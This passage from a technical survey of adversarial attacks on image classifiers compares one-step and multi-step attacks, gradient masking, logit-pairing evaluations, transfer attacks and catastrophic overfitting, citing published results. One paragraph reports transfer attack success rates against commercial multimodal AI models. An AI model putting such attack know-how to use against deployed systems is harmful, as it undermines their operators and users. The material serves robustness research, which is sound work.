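Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD, giving every attack five runs of 100 steps. The comparison is a fair test of how to choose the step size, but it can't show whether one run of 500 steps would have done better.

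None of these papers compares $n$ one-step runs from random starts with a single run of $n$ steps, which would be the most direct test. The closest evidence is from Tramèr and colleagues, who measured error rates on Inception v3 of 80.0% for a random step plus one gradient step and 86.3% for two gradient steps. These rates don't settle the question, because running the random-start attack twice could have produced an error rate anywhere from 80.0%, if the same images resisted both times, to 96.0%, if every image had the same 80.0% chance of being misclassified on each run.

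## Why the gap differs between models

Replacing one gradient step with 20 lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by about 10 points at a budget of 8/255. On the undefended Inception v3, replacing one least-likely-class step with ten lowers accuracy by about 25 points. The same change lowers accuracy by more than 71 points on an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained against the one-step version of that attack. The two Inception networks have the same architecture and were tested with the same attacks, so the difference must come from training, which changes the shape of the loss around each image.

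### How far the loss is from linear

FGSM chooses its step from a linear prediction of the loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error in that prediction anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \Big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \sum_i g_i \delta_i \Big|$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the clean image, and the formula omits the weights and the label because they stay fixed. This local linearity error $\gamma$ has the same units as the loss and is zero when the loss is exactly linear across the box.

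When $\gamma$ is small, FGSM is nearly the best possible attack. The earlier limit on the gap for a smooth loss holds for any loss, with $\gamma$ in place of $C\varepsilon^2$:

$$\text{highest loss in the box} - \text{loss after FGSM} \;\le\; 2\gamma$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.05, extra steps can't raise the loss by more than 0.1 beyond what FGSM achieves, so they can change the outcome only for images that FGSM leaves very close to being misclassified.

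The two-pixel loss $u + v - 3uv$ has the linear prediction $u + v$, so the error is $3|uv|$ and $\gamma$ is 3 at the full budget. The bound allows a gap of 6, and the actual gap is 4. A large $\gamma$ allows a gap but doesn't always produce one. With a quarter of the budget, $\gamma$ is about 0.19 and FGSM finds the highest loss.

A small $\gamma$ doesn't make a network robust either. If the loss is linear but steep, $\gamma$ is zero and a single FGSM step raises the loss a great deal. Qin and colleagues prove that

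$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\le\; \Big|\sum_i g_i \delta_i\Big| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

so the loss is sure to stay low if it starts low, its slope is gentle and the linear prediction is accurate.

$\gamma$ was measured during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture each time but a different number of PGD steps in the training attack. The table gives robust accuracy under the strongest attack used, which targets each wrong class in turn.

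| Training steps | Typical γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 in the cross-entropy means the probability of the true class is off by a factor of about 22,000, while an error of 0.1 means it is off by a factor of about 1.1. Qin and colleagues searched for the largest error with 50 gradient steps, which may miss it, so these values of $\gamma$ are lower bounds, just as the loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the highest loss.

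### Training the loss to be linear

If poor linearity lets a network resist weak attacks while strong ones still succeed, a defender can penalize it directly. Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularizer (LLR) adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$L(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\, \Big|\sum_i g_i \delta_i^*\Big|$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the penalties. Each training step starts from a random point in the box and takes a few gradient steps to find $\delta^*$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the clean loss, the error of the linear prediction and the slope towards $\delta^*$. Because the method needs a smooth loss, Qin and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus units, which bend gradually.

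The next table compares three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, all with softplus units, at 8/255. The second and third attacks use 200 steps and 20 random starts.

| Training method | 20 steps | 200 steps, 20 starts | Same, aimed at each wrong class | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% | 8.0 points |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% | 2.2 points |
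| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% | 3.1 points |

LLR reduced the fall in accuracy from 8.0 points to 3.1 and had the highest accuracy under the strongest attack. TRADES had an even smaller fall without explicitly penalizing $\gamma$. For adversarial training, most of the fall came from aiming the attack at each wrong class, not from adding steps and restarts. All of these attacks are multi-step, so the table doesn't measure the gap between FGSM and PGD.

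The results with very cheap training attacks are better evidence that linearity matters. When Qin and colleagues used only two gradient steps per image and penalized only $\gamma$, robust accuracy was 44.50%, whereas two-step adversarial training gave 0.00%. The values of $\gamma$ were similar to those after adversarial training with 20 steps. With one step, though, the penalty gave only 1.60%. (Gradient alignment, a later remedy for collapse in single-step training, also tries to keep the gradient nearly constant across the box.)

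On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps had 47.0% accuracy under an untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR trained in 7 hours and adversarial training took 36 on the same number of processors. Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, but sampling error probably doesn't explain an accuracy difference this large. At 16/255, LLR was no more accurate under attack (6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training), and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

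### A network that resists only one-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with nothing to keep its loss linear. They replaced half of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions made by the one-step least-likely-class attack. They varied the attack's budget at random, up to 16/255, because a network trained with a fixed budget resisted only attacks with that budget.

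| Budget ε | Trained network, one step | Trained network, iterated | Undefended network, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Clean accuracy was about 77.5%, so the one-step attack barely affected the trained network. At 8/255, training had raised accuracy by 47 points under the one-step attack but by only 1.2 points under the ten-step attack. When the iterated attack used the true label instead, the trained network's accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the undefended network's 26.4%.

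Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one kind of one-step attack made the network more resistant to the other one-step attacks they tried, so it hadn't merely memorized one attack's output. They also trained on iterated attacks, but this took much more computation and gave no useful robustness.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM, and it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on FGSM images at 2/255, 87.6% at 4/255, 88.7% at 8/255 and 87.0% at 16/255. The attack raised accuracy by up to 12 points, so the network's accuracy on FGSM images doesn't measure its robustness.

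"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that some models trained on FGSM images classify them more accurately than clean images, and attributes this to label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to calculate the sign of each pixel change, and the resulting pattern can reveal the label to the network. Training can strengthen the effect, because the same weights determine both the pattern and how the network responds to it.

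Small changes add up for the network just as they do for an attacker. Suppose, as a simplification, that FGSM adds the same pattern of signs to every photograph of a cat. A unit whose 3,072 weights are +1 or −1 in the same pattern would receive an extra input of

$$3{,}072 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 96$$

from an attacked cat. An unrelated pattern would typically change the input by less than 2 in either direction. Real FGSM patterns vary from image to image, but they only need enough in common for the network to recognize them.

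Kurakin and colleagues say an image leaks its label if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack doesn't. An older MNIST network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected.

The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used iterated attacks, presumably because the patterns these attacks produce are less predictable. It also disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label, so Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with the network's own predicted label. However, training on FGSM examples made with the predicted label worked badly. In a shorter comparison, a network trained this way had only 40.9% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at 8/255, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training.

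Label leaking doesn't explain the 71-point gap, because the network in the table was trained on least-likely-class images. In a control experiment with that attack, accuracy was lower on attacked images (73.4% at 8/255) than on clean ones (77.3%), so there was no sign of label leaking. Networks trained this way still failed almost completely against the iterated attack.

### Gradient masking

The better explanation is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the network's gradients no longer finds them. One-step adversarial training favors any weights that give a low loss at the image the one-step attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network can meet this condition by having a low loss throughout the box, or by having high losses elsewhere in the box and a gradient that leads the attack to a harmless image. The training loss can be equally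 low in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of network training has produced.

They examined Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network on 1,000 images. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the iterated attack's loss on an undefended Inception v3 and about 7% on the trained network. (The paper first describes the 19% as a distance from the best loss, but only a ratio fits the argument.) The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the images was 0.13 on the undefended network and 0.02 on the trained one. By the same conversion as before, 0.02 means that about 51% of the signs agree. In the earlier linear example, that much agreement shifts the score roughly as much as random noise does.

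The gradient's average size was 0.17 on the trained network and 0.10 on the undefended one, so this isn't the kind of masking in which a computer rounds tiny gradients to zero. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that it curved sharply near the clean image, where FGSM calculates its gradient. Over the rest of the box, the loss had a different slope.

Such a bend can make FGSM step in the wrong direction. For example, let $t$ be the distance from the clean image along one direction, in pixel levels from −8 to 8. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 per level as $t$ increases, except between −1 and 1, where it falls by 0.5 per level. FGSM starts at 0, where the slope is negative, so it moves to −8 and lowers the loss by 3, whereas moving to +8 would have raised it by 3.

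Two gradient steps of four levels each do little better, because the first goes to −4 and the second returns to 0. In this example, a random step of four levels up or down followed by one gradient step of four levels works better. The random step takes the attacker outside the bend, and the gradient step then leads either to +8, for a gain of 3, or back to 0, for no gain, so the average gain is 1.5.

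Tramèr and colleagues found the same order on Kurakin and colleagues' network at 16/256. The error rate was 26.6% for the one-step attack, 58.3% for two gradient steps, and 64.8% for a random step followed by a gradient step. The gradient at the clean image was thus a less useful first step than a random direction. On the undefended Inception v3, a second gradient step was more useful than the random step. An Inception ResNet v2 trained against the same one-step attack had error rates of 21.4%, 41.6% and 37.5% under these three attacks, so its masking was less extreme.

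Adding the random step to the training attack doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it had over 90% accuracy against the same randomized attack but only 18.0% against PGD-20.

Masking can develop gradually or appear suddenly, as in the collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM and PGD images had similar average losses early in FGSM training on CIFAR-10, but PGD images had much higher losses by the end. With PGD training, the gap stayed small throughout.

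### When multi-step attacks fail too

PGD with small steps can get stuck at a local peak in the loss. In the one-direction example, PGD with very small steps reaches +8 only from a random start above +1, which happens 44% of the time. Otherwise it ends near a small peak at −1. A longer step can sometimes get past the peak, and another random start may avoid it. On a network with many such peaks, even testing with PGD can greatly overestimate robustness.

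This happened with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed for ImageNet. It adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network gives different scores (logits) to an image and its attacked version:

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_i^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $m$ is the number of image pairs in a batch, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of scores. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy against perturbations of up to 16/255 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 3.9% for PGD adversarial training. Each of their attacks targeted a chosen wrong class and took at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 20/255, less than the 32/255 needed to cross the allowed range from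 one end to the other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used Kannan and colleagues' test code and found that raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran a standard PGD attack with randomly chosen target classes for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. The loss around some images was bumpier than on an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps.

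The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Kannan and colleagues said their published figures came from models they hadn't released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided this problem in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) by attacking the same weights with several settings. The table gives their results on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at 16/255 with random target classes.

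| Network | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | Same, 100 random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The logit-pairing model is more accurate than the adversarially trained model under the ten-step attack, but less accurate under the stronger attacks. Increasing the step size and the number of steps lowered the logit-pairing model's accuracy by 21.8 percentage points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 6.4. Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size and the number of steps together, so the 21.8-point drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

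Restarts mattered more for logit squeezing, a related defence that penalizes large scores. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a network trained this way had 70.6% accuracy under 40 steps of 2.55/255 and 39.0% under 200 steps of 50/255. With 10,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 5.0%. Under the same three attacks, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.7% and then 88.0%. Against a similar defence, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake for some digits. Restarts help most in cases like these, where each run has a small but nonzero chance of success.

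Some forms of logit pairing failed, but adversarial logit pairing held up at least as well as ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, a network trained with it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, slightly more than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the accuracies were 10.7% and 6.7%. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether these results reflected real robustness or gradient masking that their attacks hadn't overcome.

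### Checks for a failed attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of their methods was to replace any part of a network that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation during the backward pass. They believed that Mądry and colleagues' PGD training didn't cause masking.

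Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded the list into a set of checks for anyone testing a defence. Three of them concern the number of steps or the budget:

- **Iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks.** An attacker with many gradients could always spend the first on FGSM and keep the result if it worked. If FGSM succeeds more often, the iterated attack is probably stuck or has a fault.
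- **More steps shouldn't weaken an attack, and eventually they should stop strengthening it.** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that success doesn't rise. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect convergence within 100 or 1,000 steps of one pixel level, but they cite a case that needed a million.
- **A larger budget should raise success, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%.** At half the pixel range, where any image can become plain grey, accuracy above random guessing means the attack has failed.

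The doubling check would probably have exposed the weakness of the ten-step tests of logit pairing. The comparison with one-step attacks wouldn't reveal the masking in Kurakin and colleagues' network, where the iterated attack beats the one-step attack by 71 points, because the comparison detects faults in the iterated attack and masking had disabled the one-step attack. The budget check can also give a false alarm when applied to a one-step attack, which can overshoot even on an undefended network.

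Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could pass every check. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) applies Athalye and colleagues' list to a new defence. Accuracy was 76.31% under PGD-1 and 43.65% under PGD-20. As the budget rose from 8/255, accuracy fell to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. These results are consistent with a working attack, but they don't justify the paper's conclusion that the defence causes no masking. If PGD-1 used a short step, it would be a weak attack because it couldn't use the whole budget. The researchers also tried 100 random points per image to find missed adversarial examples, whereas Athalye and colleagues had suggested at least 100,000.

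## How the number of steps affects attacks carried over to another model

A transfer attack computes all its gradients on a source network, whose weights the attacker has, and uses the resulting image against a target network. It works only if an image with a high loss on the source also has a high loss on the target. Extra steps usually raise the loss on the source, but they can make the image less effective against the target.

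### One step and twenty steps on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, using four Inception networks in turn as the source. They kept the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that also fooled the target. The table shows the results with one Inception v3 as the source. The second Inception v3 has the same design but started training from different random weights. The last column counts all 1,000 images, whether or not they fooled the source.

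| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to second Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Error rate on second Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| True label, 20 steps | 78% | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Least likely class, 20 steps | 100% | 13% | 9% | 32% |

The attack that most often fooled the source network had the lowest transfer rate. The attacks ranked in the same order by transfer rate for all twelve pairs of networks, and Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are best when the attacker doesn't have the target network's weights.

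The transfer rates exaggerate FGSM's advantage, however, because each attack's rate counts only the images on which that attack succeeded. FGSM fails on more images than the iterated attacks, and the images on which it succeeds are probably easier ones that would also fool another network more often. Over all 1,000 images, FGSM and the iterated true-label attack had almost the same error rate on the second Inception v3. FGSM still had the higher error rate for every pair, by 1 to 10 points. The gap was wider in top-5 errors, at 28% for FGSM and 17% for the iterated attack on the second Inception v3.

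The least-likely-class result is harder to interpret because this attack differs from FGSM in both its number of steps and its loss. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so an error rate of 32% means the attack achieved very little. Kurakin and colleagues don't give transfer rates for the one-step version, so the poor transfer could come largely from aiming at an unlikely class.

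### Fitting the source too closely

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but they didn't test this. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* develops the same idea, arguing that FGSM "underfits" the source because it relies on a linear approximation, while an iterated attack reaches a nearby local maximum of the source's loss that the target may not have.

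The two-pixel loss from earlier shows how this can happen. Let the source's loss be $u + v - 3uv$, so that FGSM ends at (1, 1) and a successful PGD run at (1, −1). Suppose the target's loss has the same gradient at the clean image but only a share $c$ of the interaction between the two pixels:

$$L_{\text{target}} = u + v - 3c\,uv$$

FGSM's image changes the target's loss by $2 - 3c$, and PGD's image changes it by $3c$. If the target has none of the interaction ($c = 0$), FGSM raises the loss by 2 and PGD leaves it unchanged, although on the source PGD raised it by 3 and FGSM lowered it by 1. If $c$ is above 1/3, PGD does better on the target too. Whether the extra steps help on the target therefore depends on how much of the source's curvature the target shares.

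In MNIST tests by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM was the stronger attack when the images came from one source network, and PGD was stronger when they came from another. The target was a PGD-trained network. Its accuracy on images computed on a network of a different design was 95.4% under FGSM and 96.4% under 40-step PGD. On images from an independently trained copy of the target, its accuracy was 96.8% under FGSM and 96.0% under PGD. The copy presumably shares more of the target's curvature. But the differences are only 80 to 100 digits in 10,000, and each comes from a single source network.

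Their CIFAR-10 results give a larger comparison. The table shows the target model's accuracy at 8/255 when the source and target share a wide architecture but started from different random weights.

| Source's training | Target's training | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| PGD | PGD | 67.0% | 64.2% |

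Mądry and colleagues also tested a narrower network as source and target. Whenever both networks had ordinary training, PGD lowered accuracy by 21 to 26 points more than FGSM did. When the source had ordinary training and the target had adversarial training, FGSM was the stronger attack in all eight cases, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. PGD was stronger again, by 1.1 to 2.8 points, in all four cases where both networks had PGD training. (The 0.0% in the first row looks odd, because PGD-7 computed on a wide, ordinarily trained network's own gradients left 4.1%. Between two narrow networks the figures were 32.9% for FGSM and 6.6% for PGD, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that one number.)

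This pattern fits the two-pixel example if networks trained in the same way have similarly curved losses. That similarity wouldn't explain why FGSM transferred better between Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception v3, which also had the same design and training. The experiments differ in dataset, step size and starting point, and neither paper isolates the cause.

### Momentum

Adding momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients, reverses the ImageNet result. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports success rates on 1,000 images that every network classified correctly before the attack. The source model is an Inception v3, the budget is 16/255, and both iterated attacks take ten steps.

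| Target | FGSM | Ten steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The researchers generated attacks on four source networks and tested each source's attacks on six other networks, three of which had been adversarially trained. FGSM beat plain iteration in 22 of the 24 cases, and iteration with momentum beat both in all 24. When they increased the number of steps from one to ten, success on the other networks gradually fell without momentum but stayed high with it.

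Their main explanation is that momentum steadies the direction of the attack, which helps it avoid loss peaks specific to the source model. They found that successive changes to the image pointed in more similar directions with momentum. But they also mention a simpler explanation, that a steadier attack may transfer better because it changes the image more. Their steps are so short that a pixel value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ only if every step moves it in the same direction, whereas FGSM changes almost every value by that much.

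The size of the change matters a good deal for transfer. Kurakin and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the number of images that fooled the source model by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target model by more than 20%. Some of FGSM's advantage over plain iteration may therefore come from the larger change it makes rather than from less overfitting.

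A second experiment in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* gives better support to the overfitting explanation. The researchers averaged the scores of three source networks and attacked the average, again with ten steps. On a fourth network that took no part in the attack, plain iteration now did better than FGSM. Success on Inception v3 was 72.1% with plain iteration and 45.7% with FGSM, and on ResNet-152 it was 43.5% and 35.9%. Momentum raised these rates to 87.9% and 69.6%. Averaging should remove many of the details that belong to one network only, so this is what overfitting would predict. (The averaged gradient may also change sign less often, which would again make the change larger.)

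Even with six source networks, one step transferred better than plain iteration to all three adversarially trained targets when the total Euclidean distance was limited. On one of these targets, the single-step attack succeeded on 32.4% of images, compared with 19.9% for plain iteration and 56.4% for iteration with momentum. The momentum attack won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to the contest's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

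### Aiming at a chosen class

A transfer attack is much harder when the target network must give one particular wrong answer. Most researchers had run these targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer, as they did for untargeted attacks, and had concluded that they hardly worked without training extra models. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that the runs were too short. Untargeted attacks levelled off quickly, but targeted attacks kept improving for hundreds of steps.

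The next table shows the share of images that the target model assigned to the chosen class, with a ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16/255. The logit loss, which the attacker minimizes, is the negative of the chosen class's score, $-z_t$.

| Target and loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121, logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
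| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16, logit loss | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3, cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3, logit loss | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit-loss attack and got similar results over five runs. Extra steps didn't always help. When VGG-16 was the source model, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on at most 0.7% of images, whatever the number of steps.

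These attacks used momentum, but momentum alone barely changed the poor success rates. The most useful addition was randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient. Each step then raises the chosen class's score on a slightly different version of the image, so a change that works on only one version tends to cancel out over many steps. This resembles averaging over several networks but needs only one. Zhao and colleagues noticed that, without a budget, the changes began to look like the chosen class. They think aiming at a class requires features that different networks, and people, recognize, which would explain why a long search on one network still helps against another.

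They attribute the advantage of the logit loss to its gradient, which doesn't shrink as cross-entropy's does when the source model grows confident in the chosen class. This explanation seems incomplete, because their attacks rescale every gradient and use only signs, so shrinking alone should have little effect. They also found the CW loss consistently worse than the logit loss, though its gradient doesn't shrink either. Both cross-entropy and CW also push down the scores of competing classes, and the strongest competitors may differ between the source and target models.

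Stopping early can also change which attack looks best. Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy with a loss designed to keep the gradient large, using several source networks similar to the target. After 20 steps, average success was 51.6% with cross-entropy and 56.8% with the other loss. After 100 steps, cross-entropy did better, with 87.7% against 84.4%.

### Where the gains stop

Later papers mostly report that the success of transferred attacks rises with the number of steps and then levels off. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested many attacks at different step counts and found that the gains usually slowed or stopped after about 20 or 30 steps. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) gives the usual number of steps as about 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for attacks aimed at a chosen class.

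Transfer success can also rise and then fall as steps are added. *LGV* (2022) compares an ordinary source network with a collection of weights saved while training that network for ten more epochs. With the ordinary source, plain iterated FGSM transferred best at around 50 steps to all eight targets. With the collection, it still transferred best at around 50 steps to targets from the ResNet family, but success on two Inception networks was already falling by that point. The ordinary source's rise up to 50 steps also contradicts the steady decline between one and ten steps in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, so plain iteration doesn't always transfer worse as steps are added.

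*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for six commercial models that accept both images and text. Average attack success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and was 84.5% at 500. The tests used 100 image pairs per model, so the small changes after 300 steps look more like a plateau than a decline.

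Transfer attacks are now normally built on iterative methods. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 transfer attacks within a common framework based on iterated FGSM. The best untargeted attack applies several transformations to each image. The strongest pair of methods combined this attack with averaging the scores of several source networks, and succeeded 78.5% of the time.

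One step transferred better than many mainly when the attacker used a single source network and computed every gradient on the untransformed image. Momentum, random transformations and additional source networks often made the extra steps useful again, so taking many steps isn't necessarily a poor way to attack an unseen network. Still, the reversal shows that a rising loss on the source is weak evidence of progress against the target. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares the problem to training a network, where a falling loss on the training images doesn't guarantee better answers on new ones. People training a network usually address this by checking progress on held-out data. An attacker can similarly test the image on a network that supplies no gradients and stop when success there no longer improves.

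## How single-step adversarial training collapses

Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* that adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes $k+1$ gradients per image. FGSM has one step, so it takes two. Over 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, FGSM training takes 20 million gradients and PGD-7 training takes 80 million.

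For several years most researchers thought the faster, single-step method of adversarial training was useless at ordinary perturbation budgets. The networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step attacks had failed almost completely against multi-step ones, and adding a random step before the gradient step hadn't made Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST network robust.

### FGSM training with a random start

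Wong and colleagues got the idea for their method from "free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that uses one backward pass to update both the pixels and the weights, and repeats each batch several times. Networks trained this way resisted PGD, although each update to the image was a full-size FGSM step. Free training starts each attack from the perturbation left by the previous one, and Wong and colleagues guessed that it worked because the attack didn't start at the clean image.

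The experiment used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and varied only the starting point and step size of FGSM. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
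| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Free, each batch repeated 8 times | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 min |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

The random start raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbations, which were made for other images and so act much like noise, gave 42.37%. A step size of 16/255, which pushes every pixel value to an edge of the allowed range, removed the benefit.

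In Wong and colleagues' own results, PGD-7 training was 4.6 points better than FGSM training with a random start, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found a similar gap at 8/255, with 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 50.48% for PGD-10. At 16/255 the gap was wider, with 22.24% for FGSM and 30.65% for PGD-10, even though they stopped training before robustness could collapse.

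The claim holds up better on the other datasets. An ImageNet network trained with FGSM at 2/255 kept 43.43% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training, while free training took 52 hours to reach 43.28%. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained networks small enough for an integer-programming solver to check exactly. At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved that no adversarial example existed for 96.8% of the digits with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training. Gradient masking can't explain this result, because the solver doesn't rely on gradients.

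The paper's best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with about 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training. Most of that saving came from Wong and colleagues' other changes, which were a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate (the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, rises from zero to a peak and falls back). With the same changes, PGD-7 training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so switching to FGSM made training faster by a factor of 2.8. An epoch of FGSM training took about a quarter of the time, as expected from the gradient count, but FGSM needed 15 epochs and PGD-7 only ten.

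### Robust against the wrong attack

Wong and colleagues also found that, in the failed runs, networks trained with plain FGSM were fairly robust to PGD for a while and then lost all of that robustness within an epoch or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when training with FGSM started from the clean image. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% in about one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack had been nearly as good as the multi-step one.

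In catastrophic overfitting, a network overfits to the attack used in training. Ordinary overfitting means that a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones, but in catastrophic overfitting the drop also occurs on the training images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, therefore define it by two attacks, a weak one for training and a stronger one for testing. At some epoch, accuracy under the weak attack suddenly rises and accuracy under the strong one suddenly falls, on both training and test images.

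Anyone who watches only the training figures will think the run is going well. Clean accuracy usually improves too. When Wong and colleagues stopped a plain FGSM run just before its collapse, the network had 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% under PGD. A run that continued to the end had 85.18% and 0.00%. (Some of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the later epochs themselves, when the learning rate is low.)

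### One collapse at close range

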